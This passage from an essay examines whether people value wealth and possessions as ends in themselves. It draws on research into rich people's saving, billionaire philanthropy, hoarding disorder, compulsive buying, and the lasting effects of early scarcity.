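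In Carroll's own version, v(w) = ln(w + 1), so a person with one unit or less spends everything and only richer people keep some. This makes wealth a luxury, which roughly fits what Llanes and colleagues found, with little difference among the bottom 60% of earners and a steep rise near the top.

In the model, even a mild liking for wealth is enough to keep a person saving once she has run out of things she really wants to buy. Carroll calculated that Bill Gates, then worth about $40 billion, would have to spend over $10 million a day to stop getting richer if his fortune earned 10% a year. He would also have to spend it on things like meals and travel, because houses, paintings and sports teams are themselves wealth.

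### Does the model make wealth an end?

The economist Joan Robinson had complained that one can justify any behaviour by inventing a utility function that assumes people like whatever they do. Carroll took the objection seriously and looked for support in what rich people say. The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt, once the richest man in the world, called money "just a way of keeping score". James Stillman, a financier of the Gilded Age, said that he and his rivals had wanted power, not money.

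These quotations support the model better than they support the idea that wealth is a final end. Hunt seems to have wanted to win, and Stillman wanted power. Carroll acknowledged that enjoying one's job, seeking status or planning a charitable foundation would all lead to nearly the same saving as loving wealth for itself. The model can therefore be right about how much people will save even if every rich person wants wealth as a means to something else.

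In later work, Francis (2008) showed that a life-cycle model with a taste for wealth can reproduce much of the concentration of wealth in the United States, as well as continued accumulation after retirement. This result makes the model more credible as a description of saving, but it doesn't distinguish Hunt's motive from a miser's either.

### Care, heirs and long lives

Ordinary retirees have good reason to hold on to money because they may live a long time and need expensive care. In *Why do the Elderly Save?*, De Nardi, French and Jones (2010) found that Americans' out-of-pocket medical costs rise quickly with both age and income. They concluded that for many elderly people, the risk of a long life with high medical costs matters more than the desire to leave a bequest. As they explained on VoxEU, Medicare covers nearly all elderly Americans, but nursing home care is virtually uninsured.

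Fear of these costs cannot explain the largest fortunes. Someone with $3 million might reasonably worry about paying for nursing care, but a few days' investment returns on $3 billion could cover it. For the very rich, the main alternative to love of wealth as an explanation for saving is the wish to leave the money to somebody.

Evidence conflicts on whether the rich save to leave an inheritance. Carroll reported a 1992 survey in which only 2% of the richest households called leaving an inheritance their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. None of the eight wealthy people in a three-hour focus group on saving gave it as a reason. However, De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* that although most households save more for medical expenses than for bequests, richer households and couples save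 more for bequests.

Both could be right, because they measured different things. Carroll used what people said, while De Nardi and colleagues inferred motives by fitting a model to how people's savings change. If a rich widow keeps more than she could need for care, the extra may show up as a bequest motive in a model that includes one but leaves out love of wealth. Carroll pointed out that his v(w) could also stand for the pleasure of leaving a bequest.

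One pattern does favour family motives. In an earlier version of the 2025 paper, De Nardi and colleagues noted that retired couples' savings tend to rise while single retirees' savings tend to fall. Couples have each other to provide for, but they have no obvious reason to love wealth more than single people do.

### How do economists try to separate the motives?

If rich people save mainly to leave bequests, those without children should spend more freely. Carroll found that essentially none of the wealthy, childless elderly people in his surveys said they usually spent more than their income, compared with 5% of those with children. He also calculated from tax data on people who died in 1982 that those without children left about as much as those with children.

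Saving by childless old people weakens the case that the rich save mainly for their children, but it does not show that they value wealth itself. Childless people may be saving for nieces or charities, or may need more money for care because they have no children to look after them. Parents may hold less at death because they have already helped their children to buy homes. The surveys also included very few wealthy, childless old people.

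Annuities offer another test. An *annuity* is a contract that pays an income for as long as the buyer lives, in return for a lump sum. Suppose the woman with $400,000 could exchange it for $24,000 a year for life. She should find this attractive if she saves only because she fears outliving her money, but not if she values the balance itself, since she would have to give it up. Carroll estimated that the average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuity-like forms, counting Social Security and home equity, while the richest 1% held 10%.

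People have many reasons to refuse an annuity. A buyer can no longer leave the lump sum to heirs or use it for a large medical bill. Annuities can also be poor value, because buyers tend to live longer than average and insurers have to charge for that. So when people refuse one, we learn only that they care about something besides the risk of outliving their savings.

How retirees treat different kinds of money is more revealing. In a paper published by a group that promotes annuities, Blanchett and Finke (2025) argue that it makes sense to spend savings more cautiously than guaranteed income, but that retirees are more cautious than economic theory predicts. InsuranceNewsNet's *Panel debates how to best give retirement clients 'a license to spend'* quotes Blanchett on his own parents, two retired educators who live entirely on their pensions. He tells them they could spend more, but "they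 just don't want to do that".

Someone who valued wealth itself would try to save from her pension too, since a dollar saved from it adds as much to her wealth as a dollar left in the bank. Retirees who spend most of their pensions but leave their savings alone seem to follow a rule of spending their income and not touching the rest. That rule would have served them well while they were working, and many may never have reconsidered it. I would therefore put more weight on habit and caution than on a love of wealth in explaining why ordinary retirees keep their savings.

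Economists also use *strategic survey questions*, which ask people to choose in imaginary situations that rule out some motives. For example, they might ask a woman of 85 to suppose that she has exactly one year to live, will need care, and has $200,000 to divide between better care and her heirs. She has no reason to save in case she lives longer than expected, so her answer shows how she weighs care against a bequest. But it cannot show a love of wealth unless she can also choose to leave the money unspent with no heir to receive it, as in the last-period test. Few people would admit to choosing that, and few can know what they would really do. So far, none of these methods has isolated a love of wealth from other motives for saving.

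### What do billionaires give away?

The problem is simpler for very rich people, since they could give away most of their money without risking their comfort. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) wrote that spending more than 1% of his fortune on himself and his family would make them no happier. He promised to give away more than 99% during his lifetime or at death.

Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded the Giving Pledge that year to persuade other billionaires to make similar promises. According to the Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026), more than 250 philanthropists have promised to give most of their wealth to charity. They can give it while alive or in their wills, so a signer can keep everything until she dies without breaking the promise.

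*The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) examined the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the pledge in its first year. Its publisher, the Institute for Policy Studies, is a think tank that campaigns for higher taxes on wealth. Thirty-two of the 57 were still billionaires, and the combined wealth of those 32 had grown by 166% after inflation. Among the living signers, only John and Laura Arnold had given away at least half of their wealth. They had donated about $4.8 billion and had $2.9 billion left. Of the 22 American signers who had died, including some who signed after the first year, eight had fulfilled their pledges, though some estates were not yet settled.

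The Giving Pledge called the report misleading, and a spokesperson complained that it excluded gifts to foundations (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). The institute did include those gifts in its total of $206 billion given by the original signers, and about 80% of that money went to private foundations. The institute objected that foundations can hold the money for years before any working charity receives it.

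A growing fortune doesn't by itself show that its owner is reluctant to give. A person with $10 billion that earns 7% a year must give away $700 million every year just to stop getting richer. But markets can't explain everything. Jeff Bezos and his former wife MacKenzie Scott both got their fortunes largely from Amazon shares, yet they have given very different amounts in recent years. *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026) reports that those gifts came to less than 0.2% of his fortune of about $377 billion. If his fortune had grown by 5% that year, it would have gained about thirty times as much as he gave. Scott had given away about 40% of her wealth by 2025, and over $7 billion in that year alone.

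Signing the pledge is also a poor guide to how much people give. Lake reports that George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth by *Forbes*'s estimate. Buffett has given away 30% of his, or more than $60 billion. Fewer people now sign. The American Bazaar cites a count of 113 families in the first five years and four in 2024. Some billionaires object to the pledge for reasons other than greed, such as believing they can do more good by building companies.

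### Waiting to give

A rich person can have good reasons to wait before giving money away. If she invests $1 billion at 7% for thirty years, she will have $7.6 billion to give. An unusually good investor may help more people by giving later, and someone busy running a company may not yet know how to give well. Buffett had this kind of plan. *Even before he was wealthy, Warren Buffett planned to give away all* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he already intended to give his money away before he had much of it. On this reading, billionaires who keep accumulating still treat wealth as a means to an end.

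This argument applies just as well the following year. If 7% growth justifies waiting from 2026 to 2027, it also justifies waiting from 2027 to 2028, and a person who never sets a date will die with the money. Carroll mentions that Andrew Carnegie promised himself he would retire once he reached a certain level of wealth, then kept going after he reached it. Carnegie eventually gave away over 90% of his fortune, but until he began giving on a large scale, nobody could have told from his accumulation alone whether he ever would.

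Leaving money to charity in a will does not settle the question either, because a donor can enjoy her fortune as an end in itself until she dies and still do a great deal of good with it afterward. Kaplow's *Utility from Accumulation* uses the idea that people value wealth itself to help explain when they give. In the United States, a gift during life brings an income tax deduction and a bequest does not, as a Jotwell review of the paper points out. A donor who waits until death also misses the pleasure of seeing her money used. If people value wealth itself, they will give less while alive and leave more at death, despite these disadvantages.

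Fear of future bills could explain why an ordinary person delays giving money away, but not why a billionaire does. She might be waiting for her investments to grow, or she might want to keep control of the money. Cornelius Vanderbilt said that giving away surplus money means giving away control, though a donor can keep much of that control by giving to a foundation she runs. Such a gift shows that she is willing to give up ownership of the money, but it doesn't show whether she would give up the power that comes with it.

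Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, distributed more than $8 billion through his foundation over about twenty years, then closed it and lived modestly on what remained. Of the 22 signers who had died, only Feeney had given away his whole fortune during his lifetime.

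## What do hoarding disorder and compulsive buying show about acquiring without use?

A billionaire can keep a fortune without losing much comfort, so it is hard to tell how much she would give up for it. People who hoard objects may give up the use of their stove, their bath and sometimes their home. Compulsive buyers run up debts for things they never use. Acquiring seems to have become an end in both cases, although most people who hoard can say what their things are for, and compulsive buyers often seem to want relief from a bad mood more than the things they buy.

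### What is hoarding disorder?

The American Psychiatric Association made hoarding disorder a separate diagnosis in 2013. The main criterion, according to MSD Manuals' *Hoarding Disorder*, is persistent difficulty parting with possessions, whatever their value. People with the disorder feel a need to save these things and find discarding them distressing. The World Health Organization's definition, reproduced in CISMeF's *Hoarding disorder*, also requires that the clutter make living spaces unsafe or hard to use. A tidy home does not rule out the disorder if relatives or cleaners did the tidying.

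People can meet these criteria without seeking out anything new, since clutter also builds up from mail and flyers, but most patients do acquire too much. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* reports excessive acquisition in 52 of 58 patients. *Prevalence, Comorbidity and Heritability of Hoarding Symptoms in Adolescence* found it in only 38% of Swedish 15-year-olds with serious symptoms, perhaps because teenagers have little money of their own. The distinction matters because people who merely cannot throw things away may not want more of them, unlike a miser, who keeps adding to his hoard.

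Like people who hoard, collectors fill their homes with things, but they usually plan what to get and stick to a theme. The American Psychiatric Association's *Hoarding disorder* describes people who hoard as acquiring things on impulse, when they see something they could own, and leaving them in disorganized piles. Collectors organize and display their things. They also take them out of normal use, as when a stamp collector puts a stamp in an album instead of on a letter. So acquiring things without using them is not in itself a sign of a disorder, and a contented collector may be a better example than a hoarder of someone who wants things for their own sake.

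Psychiatrists used to treat hoarding as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Someone with OCD may live in clutter because she is afraid to touch contaminated objects, or because she has to check everything before she throws it out. She usually finds these urges unwelcome. By contrast, *Overlapping Spectrum of Impulsivity and Compulsivity Across Psychiatric Disorders* reports that most people with hoarding disorder see their behaviour as consistent with who they are, and that some get pleasure or relief from acquiring. In the comorbidity study, 18 of the 68 patients had both disorders.

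Estimates of the prevalence of hoarding disorder have ranged from 1.5% to 6% of the population, according to *Prevalence of Hoarding Disorder* (2019). Postlethwaite (2018), in *The Emotional Experience of Hoarding Disorder*, pooled 12 samples with 53,378 people and estimated a prevalence of 2.5%. *Hoarding symptoms are associated with higher rates of disability* found scores above a clinical cut-off in 5.7% of 16,312 people. However, most of these people were over 50, and a high questionnaire score is not a diagnosis.

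Hoarding symptoms first appear at an average age of 16.7, according to Zaboski, Merritt and colleagues (2019), who pooled 25 studies. They also found signs of a second group with a different typical age of onset. *Hoarding Symptoms Are Not Exclusive to Hoarders* describes hoarding disorder as a chronic condition that rarely goes away by itself. In twin studies, genetic differences account for about half of the variation in hoarding, but there are few genetic studies of people with a diagnosis.

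This history does not fit Mill's and Allport's accounts very well. Both men described people who first saved for a good reason and only later came to love saving. Many people who hoard already had trouble with possessions as teenagers, before they had a household to provide for. Their saving may never have worked well as a means.

### Why is it so hard to throw out a newspaper?

Randy Frost and Tamara Hartl proposed the most influential explanation of hoarding in *A cognitive-behavioral model of compulsive hoarding* (1996). They traced it to problems with processing information, problems with emotional attachment, avoidance, and mistaken beliefs about possessions.

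Suppose a man finds an old newspaper in a pile on his kitchen table. He has trouble concentrating and sorting things into categories, so he can't decide whether the newspaper is important or where it belongs. He believes he may need one of the articles, and that throwing the newspaper away would be wasteful. It also reminds him of the week his daughter visited. Thinking about recycling it makes him anxious, so he puts it back on the pile, and the anxiety fades.

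That relief rewards him for keeping the newspaper, and like the dogs that kept jumping their hurdle, he never finds out that he would not have missed it. After a few thousand such decisions, he can no longer use the table. Later versions of the model include the pleasure of acquiring things as well as the distress of losing them.

Each decision to keep an object can look sensible even though keeping them all is absurd. Suppose the man has 5,000 objects in a spare bedroom, and each has a 1% chance of being useful this year and would cost $2 to replace. Keeping any one of them saves him two cents a year on average and takes up hardly any space. Keeping them all saves him about $100 a year, but he could rent out the empty room for $4,800 a year. If he considers only one object at a time, he will keep everything and still think of each object as a means to an end.

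### What do people say their things are for?

Smith, Nathwani and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs about possessions associated with Hoarding Disorder*, reviewed 30 studies of how people with serious hoarding problems think about their belongings. Most of the studies asked about four kinds of belief: feeling emotionally attached to an object, feeling responsible for looking after it and not wasting it, needing it to remember something, and wanting to keep control over it. People who held these beliefs more strongly tended to hoard more severely, with a correlation of 0.43. Attachment and responsibility were somewhat more strongly linked to hoarding than memory and control.

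A correlation of 0.43 means that differences in belief account for less than a fifth of the differences in severity. The review could not establish whether the beliefs or the hoarding came first, because all its data came from a single point in time. Smith and colleagues rated 25 of the 30 studies as poor and none as good. In one Australian study of 117 people during the coronavirus pandemic, depression, anxiety and a sense of helplessness predicted how badly people hoarded, but their beliefs about possessions did not.

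Avoiding waste is a recurring reason in studies of hoarding. Dozier and Ayers asked 84 people with hoarding disorder why they acquired things, and only the wish not to waste something useful helped to predict severity after they accounted for the other reasons. In a comparison of 29 people who hoarded with 20 collectors, those who hoarded were more likely to mention waste, but the two groups were about equally likely to say that they kept things for sentimental reasons, for future use or as part of their identity. With so few people, the comparison could have missed other differences.

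Someone who says she keeps a jar so that it won't go to waste wants it to be useful, though not necessarily to her, so she should be glad to give it to a neighbour who makes jam. If she refuses and leaves it in a cupboard for another ten years, avoiding waste cannot be her only reason for keeping it. She may want to be the one who saves it, or find it painful to let go.

Other reasons for keeping things don't involve future use. Tinlin and colleagues sorted 32 people by their beliefs and found four main outlooks. Some saw their things as expressions of who they were. Others felt morally responsible for them, valued them as stable and predictable, or thought of them as beings with feelings. A person who keeps her late mother's coat to remember her by is using it just by keeping it, so she hasn't forgotten what it is for.

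Psychiatric News' *Hoarding* describes a woman who saved bottle caps because she appreciated their shapes, colours and textures. She seems to have valued each cap for itself, as someone might value a painting, so the caps were ends from the start rather than means that became ends. Her love of many particular objects also differs from a love of acquisition like that of Simmel's miser, who does not care which coins he has as long as there are more of them.

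Psychiatric News also asks whether such attachments are the core of hoarding or only rationalizations. People often explain their behaviour after the fact, and someone who feels a strong urge to keep a bottle cap will probably find something to like about it. Researchers therefore need to see how people act when they have to part with their things, and whether they act differently once their beliefs change.

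### Keeping or shredding junk mail

Scientific American's *Brain Scans of Hoarders Reveal Why They Never De-Clutter* describes a study, published in 2012, in which David Tolin and colleagues scanned people's brains while they made real decisions about their own papers. The participants, 43 with hoarding disorder, 31 with OCD and 33 with neither, brought unsorted papers from home, such as junk mail and newspapers. The researchers added 50 papers of their own to 50 of each participant's, showed them one at a time and asked whether to keep or discard each one. They shredded the discarded papers in front of the participants, who knew from a practice session that this would happen.

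The people who hoarded kept about 21 of their own 50 papers, while those with OCD kept 13 and the healthy group kept 10. They also took a little longer to decide than the healthy group (2.8 seconds versus 2.3) and felt more anxious, indecisive and sad.

When people who hoarded decided whether to discard their own papers, two brain regions, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, were unusually active. The same regions were unusually inactive when the papers belonged to the researchers. Both regions help people judge risk and importance. NIMH's *Brain Hubs Boil When Hoarders Face Pitching Their Own Stuff* also reports that the abnormal activity was greater in people with more severe symptoms and in those who rated themselves more indecisive.

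Tolin and colleagues concluded that the main problem for people with the disorder is avoiding decisions about possessions, and that they are not necessarily eager to keep everything. The participants agreed to shred more than half of their own papers, which does not look like a simple love of having things. Ownership also made a large difference to their brain activity, whereas a person who wanted as much paper as possible should care about any paper she is free to keep. The conclusion also fits the man with the newspaper, who puts it back on the pile because he cannot make up his mind.

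But the scans cannot show why a particular paper mattered. Someone who loved a flyer for itself and someone who worried about needing its phone number might both feel anxious about shredding it, and the same brain regions might respond in both. Researchers could help separate these motives by telling participants that a perfect digital copy of every paper was already safe at home. Those who wanted only the information should then be willing to let the paper go.

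### What treatment changes

If hoarding no longer depended on what people believe their things are for, correcting those beliefs should make little difference. In cognitive behavioural therapy, the usual treatment, therapists try to correct them. Patients also practise sorting and discarding, and learn to make decisions and plan their time.

O'Brien and Laws (2025), in *Decluttering Minds*, pooled 47 groups totaling 1,343 patients and found large average improvements after psychological treatment. In the eight randomized trials, treated patients also hoarded considerably less than untreated ones. But on the most common questionnaire, average scores fell by only about 15 points. Patients in the comorbidity study averaged about 62, so a typical patient would drop to about 47, still above the usual cut-off of 41. In 37 of the 45 groups with scores on this questionnaire, the average score was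 still in the clinical range after treatment.

Even these modest gains may be exaggerated. Patients rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had received treatment, and nearly one in five dropped out of the studies that compared scores before and after. Improvements also tended to be smaller in studies with longer follow-ups, and no follow-up lasted more than a year. *Non-immersive virtual environments for the treatment of hoarding disorder* reports that only 24% to 43% of patients improve to a clinically significant degree with cognitive behavioural therapy, and that up to half of people with the disorder refuse it or leave early. *Professionals' and non‐professionals' experiences of working with people with Hoarding Disorder* reports that 46% to 76% of people with OCD improve that much.

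Beliefs seem to change along with behaviour. Smith and colleagues cite two treatment studies in which weaker beliefs about possessions helped explain the improvement in hoarding. *Neuroscience research finds brain changes linked to improvements during hoarding disorder treatment* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study of 58 patients who imagined keeping or discarding items before and after group therapy. Their beliefs weakened, and this was associated with greater activity in brain regions involved in decision-making and emotion. Kelly Knowles, who led the study, cautioned that nobody knows whether the new beliefs changed the brain activity or whether either caused the improvement.

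This is reasonable evidence that hoarding depends partly on beliefs about what things are for, and to that extent people still keep things as a means to something else. However, patients who practise throwing things away may find that it hurts less each time, and then report weaker beliefs because they no longer need an excuse to keep things. O'Brien and Laws also found that cognitive behavioural therapy did no better than other psychological treatments, so changing beliefs may not be essential to treatment.

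Acceptance and commitment therapy, one of the alternatives, encourages patients to make choices based on what they value. Hoarding improved considerably in the three groups that received it, although one group consisted of students with an average age of about 20. Reminding patients of their other values probably wouldn't help if they cared only about their possessions. The symptoms that remain after treatment are harder to interpret. They may reflect an attachment to possessions that argument can't change, or only poor concentration and a habit formed over decades.

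### Buying for the sake of buying

The psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described a disorder of buying in the early twentieth century. Researchers now often call it *compulsive buying-shopping disorder*, but it still lacks settled diagnostic criteria. Laskowski, Trotzke and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of clinicians' and researchers' ratings of proposed diagnostic criteria*, worked on proposed criteria in a Delphi study, in which experts rate suggestions over several rounds to see where they agree. *Effects of acute stress on cue reactivity and implicit cognitions* lists the disorder's main features as urges to buy, buying to control one's feelings, and failed attempts to stop despite the harm.

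Compulsive buying appears to be more common than hoarding. *Impulsivity and compulsivity in compulsive buying* cites pooled estimates of 4.9% of adults and 8.3% of university students, and reports a higher risk among people who are young or have low incomes. The two problems often occur together. *Comorbidity in Hoarding Disorder* cites one study in which more than half of the people who hoarded also bought compulsively, and another in which nearly two thirds did.

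*Different facets of compulsive buying among Chinese students* quotes a definition of compulsive buying as a preoccupation with buying that feels irresistible and often leads to purchases the person neither uses nor needs. Some compulsive buyers hide their purchases or give them away as presents. A person who gives away most of what she buys accumulates little, so owning things can hardly be her goal. Like Trader the capuchin, she seems to get more from the transaction than from the goods.

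A compulsive buyer may be buying to feel better rather than for the sake of the transaction. *Pathological buying on the rise?* cites a long-standing definition of compulsive buying as a repeated response to "negative events or feelings". Buying feels good at first, but guilt, distress and debt follow. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister, then puts a pair of shoes in her online basket. Before she pays, her sister calls to apologize. If the woman then closes the page, she wanted the shoes as a way to feel better. If she buys them anyway, and also buys things on days when nothing is wrong, she may have come to want buying regardless of her mood.

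This is different from the saver who loves the feeling of having a large balance. She takes pleasure in the balance itself, and nothing else could replace it. The woman with the shoes had a problem that came from somewhere else, and her sister's apology solved it better than the shoes could have.

Craving complicates this explanation. *Overlapping Phenotypes of Compulsive Buying-Shopping Disorder and Borderline Personality Disorder* reports that pictures and other reminders of shopping set off stronger cravings in compulsive buyers than in other people. Buyers with stronger cravings or more severe symptoms also make worse decisions while looking at these reminders. An advertisement might therefore make a compulsive buyer want to shop even if she was already in a good mood. If her craving grows but her enjoyment does not, she is like an addict who wants a drug without liking it.

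Researchers disagree about whether this makes compulsive buying an addiction. The World Health Organization's current classification places it among disorders of impulse control, while some researchers think it belongs with OCD because they see buying as an attempt to deal with bad feelings. *Psychosocial Functioning of Individuals at Risk of Developing Compulsive Buying Disorder* argues that calling it an addiction is justified only if theories of addiction apply to it. The evidence on craving suggests that they do, at least for some buyers. Researchers on all sides describe people who are trying to feel better or failing to resist an urge, not people who just want to own more.

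### Do possessions outweigh everything else?

Scientific American describes Jill, a 60-year-old woman who appeared on the television programme *Hoarders*. She had escaped extreme poverty and now filled her refrigerator, cupboards and the rest of her home with food. She sometimes had to tape the freezer door shut, and spoiled food covered most of her kitchen. Like the void banknotes, rotten food can no longer serve its original purpose. If she knew that a grapefruit was rotten and still refused to let anybody throw it out, that would suggest she valued it apart from its use. But she may have mistakenly thought it was still good, or never got round to clearing it away.

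Satiation is easier to judge. A person who can't reach her stove has more things than she can use, and if she keeps acquiring, she is well past the point where a sensible planner would stop. One American health department spent $16,000 clearing a house and storing its contents, and a year and a half later the house was full again. The owner might have loved having things, or she might have kept misjudging which things she would need.

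A free clear-out would take away the owner's possessions, so it is not comparable to the nephew's free offer to mend the roof. A fairer offer would be a large, dry storeroom next door, with someone to carry the boxes and bring back anything she asked for. If she accepted and began cooking again, she would have wanted to use her kitchen all along, but wanted to keep her possessions more. If she left the kitchen empty, she might no longer care about cooking, or she might be too depressed to start.

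Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but there are signs that people keep their earlier goals. Compulsive buyers feel ashamed of their debts and keep trying to stop, which makes little sense unless they still care about their finances and families. Many people who hoard enter treatment. The evidence is weaker for those who refuse it and for the many who do not recognize that they have a problem. Even someone who refuses to discard her belongings, though, may very much want her kitchen back, but not enough to part with them.

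### Why patients may differ from ordinary savers

Patients are a poor sample for estimating how often acquisition damages people's other ends, because nobody is diagnosed unless it has already done some damage. A woman who keeps 3,000 books she will never read, but pays her bills and has friends round for dinner, would not be diagnosed, though owning books may be an added end for her. Someone who studied only patients would miss people like her and might conclude that loving possessions always damages the rest of a person's life.

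About 80% of patients in the comorbidity study also had at least one other psychiatric disorder, and 20 of the 68 had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which can make sorting and deciding difficult. Someone equally fond of old newspapers but with good concentration might read them, recycle most of them and never come to a psychiatrist's attention.

Still, patients and other people may differ mainly in degree. *Hoarding disorder* (2015) places saving and collecting on a continuum from ordinary behaviour to the disorder. In *Neural correlates of overvaluation and the effort to save possessions*, Liu, Vickers and colleagues (2023) connect hoarding with the *endowment effect*, the common tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. They had 31 people decorate pretzels, then measured how much they overvalued their own pretzels and how they felt about losing them. Reluctance to give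 up a pretzel one has just decorated may be a mild form of what a patient feels about discarding junk mail.

Money, however, lacks most of what makes objects hard to part with. One dollar is like another, so no particular dollar serves as a reminder of a daughter's visit. A bank balance takes up no space and doesn't need sorting. Someone who can't decide what to do with old newspapers accumulates them, whereas the same indecision about money may lead to spending as easily as saving.

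## Does early scarcity create a lasting habit of saving or hoarding?

Early scarcity does seem to make people a little more careful with money and food decades later, but mostly in ways that suggest they expect hard times to return. There is much less evidence that they come to want savings or stores for their own sake, and childhood poverty is a poor explanation for hoarding disorder. Individual cases can suggest a stronger link. Jill, the woman who filled her home with food until much of it rotted, had escaped extreme poverty, and Allport's miser learned thrift in hard times.

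### Hungry young rats

In the classic experiment, published in 1941, the psychologist J. McVicker Hunt kept young rats short of food for about two weeks, starting at 24 days old for some and 32 for others, while their littermates ate freely. All the rats then had plenty of food for about five months, and as adults the deprived rats and their littermates hoarded about equally. Hunt then put them all on short rations for several days. After that, the rats deprived from 24 days old hoarded roughly two and a half times as many pellets as their littermates. The rats deprived from 32 days old did not clearly differ from theirs.

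In 1947, Hunt and three colleagues again found more hoarding after early hunger, according to Bentley's *The Effects of Subcortical Brain Damage on Hoarding* (1967). However, Beach and Jaynes (1954) reviewed research on early experience in general in *Effects of Early Experience Upon The Behavior of Animals* and judged much of the evidence equivocal. One possibility they raised was that animals simply keep habits they formed when young.

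Early hunger affected hoarding in Hunt's rats only when they were hungry again, so they seem to have kept a stronger response to scarcity rather than a constant desire to hoard. A rat that wanted a pile of pellets for its own sake should build one whether or not food is short.

Adult rats behave in much the same way. In the usual test, a rat gets a short period each day to run down an alley to a bin and carry pellets back to its cage. John Stamm, a biologist at Caltech, wrote that a rat that has been short of food may bring back as many as 120 pellets in half an hour. If it then has food in its cage all the time, its hoarding drops sharply, usually after several days. When food becomes scarce again, it immediately hoards about as much as before.

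Rats also tend to hoard what they lack. Thirsty rats collected cotton soaked in water, and in Bentley's review, rats deprived of B vitamins for weeks came to favour pellets that contained them. Stamm reported that rats refused wooden blocks that looked and smelled like food, although other researchers have seen rats hoard such blocks. This suggests that rats usually hoard food for its value as food.

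In an experiment that points the other way, Miller and Postman let rats hoard from a shared bin. Some preferred to take pellets from one another's cages, and the rats that lost pellets did not resist. Bentley reports that this seemed to support the idea that rats hoard for the sake of the activity, not for the food they accumulate. If so, they resemble Trader, the capuchin who liked swapping chips more than having them. But the rats also had little reason to fight over a few pellets when a full bin was nearby.

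Heredity can matter at least as much as experience. Stamm compared inbred strains of rats and found that one hoarded a median of 47 pellets per trial and another only 7. Stamm attributed the difference to genes rather than early hunger. Some rats of the first strain were still hoarding after 16 days with food always in the cage, so they come closer than Hunt's rats to hoarding regardless of need.

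### Three people with full cellars

Suppose Anna went hungry as a child and now keeps 100 kilos of rice in her cellar. Replacing what spoils costs $60 a year. The rice would be worth $6,000 to her in a famine, so it is worth keeping if the chance of a famine is more than 1% a year.

Anna thinks the chance of another famine is 3%, which makes the rice worth $180 a year to her. She may be far too pessimistic, but she wants the rice as a means to an end. Boris is certain there will never be another famine. He likes having the rice and would be sorry to see the cellar half empty, so for him it has become an end in itself. Clara buys a new sack every October because she always has.

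Suppose the government opens a warehouse on their street with free rice for everyone in an emergency, and all three believe the guarantee. Anna lets her stockpile run down, but Boris keeps his. Clara will probably go on buying for a while, but if her shop stops selling large sacks, she won't look for another shop, whereas Boris will.

A fourth person might be as certain as Boris that no famine is coming and still panic at the sight of an empty shelf. If treatment cured her panic and she then gave the rice away, she had kept it to stay calm rather than for its own sake.

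Most studies of hardship record only how much people save or store, so all four people would look alike in them. To tell them apart, researchers also need to know what each person expects, or to see what each does once they feel safe.

### Stock market crashes and unemployment

Americans who lived through the Great Depression have a reputation for avoiding stocks. Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies* tested this idea using surveys of household finances going back to the 1960s. Because the Depression generation differed from younger people in age and much else, the study tracked how the gap in stock ownership between old and young changed over time. In the 1960s, older people remembered the Depression, while younger people had mostly seen good returns. By the early 1980s, young people had mostly seen poor returns, while older people had also lived through better markets. As the researchers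 expected, stock ownership among the young had fallen relative to ownership among the old.

People who had lived through worse stock returns were less willing to take financial risks. Fewer of them owned stocks, and those who owned stocks invested a smaller share of their money in them. The effect faded over time. Malmendier and Nagel estimated that the 2008 crash would make up 6.7% of a 30-year-old's weighted experience of the market in 2009, but only 1.7% thirty years later.

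*Depression Babies* did not try to find out whether experience had changed people's beliefs or their preferences. The published version does report that people with worse experiences were more pessimistic about future stock returns, which suggests that beliefs were at least part of the explanation. Poor returns on stocks or bonds also put people off only that kind of asset. This too points to beliefs, because if hardship had given people a general love of safety, I would expect one bad experience to make them cautious about both.

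The effect of economic experience may also depend on where a person grew up. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted stock ownership among people raised in West Germany, but not among those raised in the communist East.

People who avoid stocks don't necessarily accumulate more, though, and may end up poorer. In *Scarred Consumption*, Malmendier and Shen (2020) studied spending, which bears more directly on saving. They followed American households from 1999 to 2013 and compared each household's spending at different times as its members' experience of unemployment changed. They excluded recent experience and controlled for income, wealth and current employment, so that the results would not just reflect people having less to spend after losing their jobs.

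Households spent about 1.8% less, or roughly $1,100 a year, for each standard-deviation increase in the unemployment rates they had lived through. Their own past unemployment had about half that effect. In separate shopping data, people with more experience of unemployment used more coupons and bought cheaper versions of the same products.

These people were also too pessimistic. In another survey, those who had lived through higher unemployment expected their finances to be worse, yet Malmendier and Shen found no robust link between such experience and actual income up to eight years later. Good times, in turn, made people spend more, especially the young. Anna would behave this way, because she would revise her estimate of the danger after every good or bad decade. If unemployment had made saving an end in itself for these people, it is less clear why a boom would undo that.

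Ten years later, households with one standard deviation more experience of unemployment in the economy had only about $1,400 more wealth. If they had cut their spending by $1,100 every year and saved the difference, they would have had about $11,000 more, even without interest. Perhaps newer experiences soon outweighed the old ones. In any case, these households gave up very little, so this doesn't suggest that saving had become more important to them than their other goals.

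### Hunger in post-war Germany

Scarcity was more severe in Germany after the Second World War, where official rations fell to between 1,200 and 1,400 calories a day in 1946 and 1947. Kesternich, Siflinger and colleagues (2013) examined whether Germans who were children at the time still spent more of their income on food after about age 50, in *Individual Behavior as a Pathway between Early-Life Shocks and Adult Health*.

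People's memories of hunger might depend on how they live now, or on whether they grew up on a farm. So Kesternich and colleagues also used official records of rations, which varied by month and between the four occupation zones. Families could not choose their rations. People who had spent at least one month of childhood on less than 1,500 calories a day were about 18 percentage points more likely to say they had suffered hunger.

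People who remembered going hungry as children spent a larger share of their income on food, but mainly if they were poor. By my reading of the estimates, a household with €1,100 a month would spend roughly two percentage points more of its income on food, or about €25 a month. Near the median income of about €2,300, the difference disappears. Estimates based on ration records were similar. Neither estimate was statistically strong for childhood as a whole, though the estimate for people who remembered hunger between the ages of 4 and 10 was stronger. The published version, *Individual behaviour as a pathway between early life shocks*, states the result only for lower-income adults.

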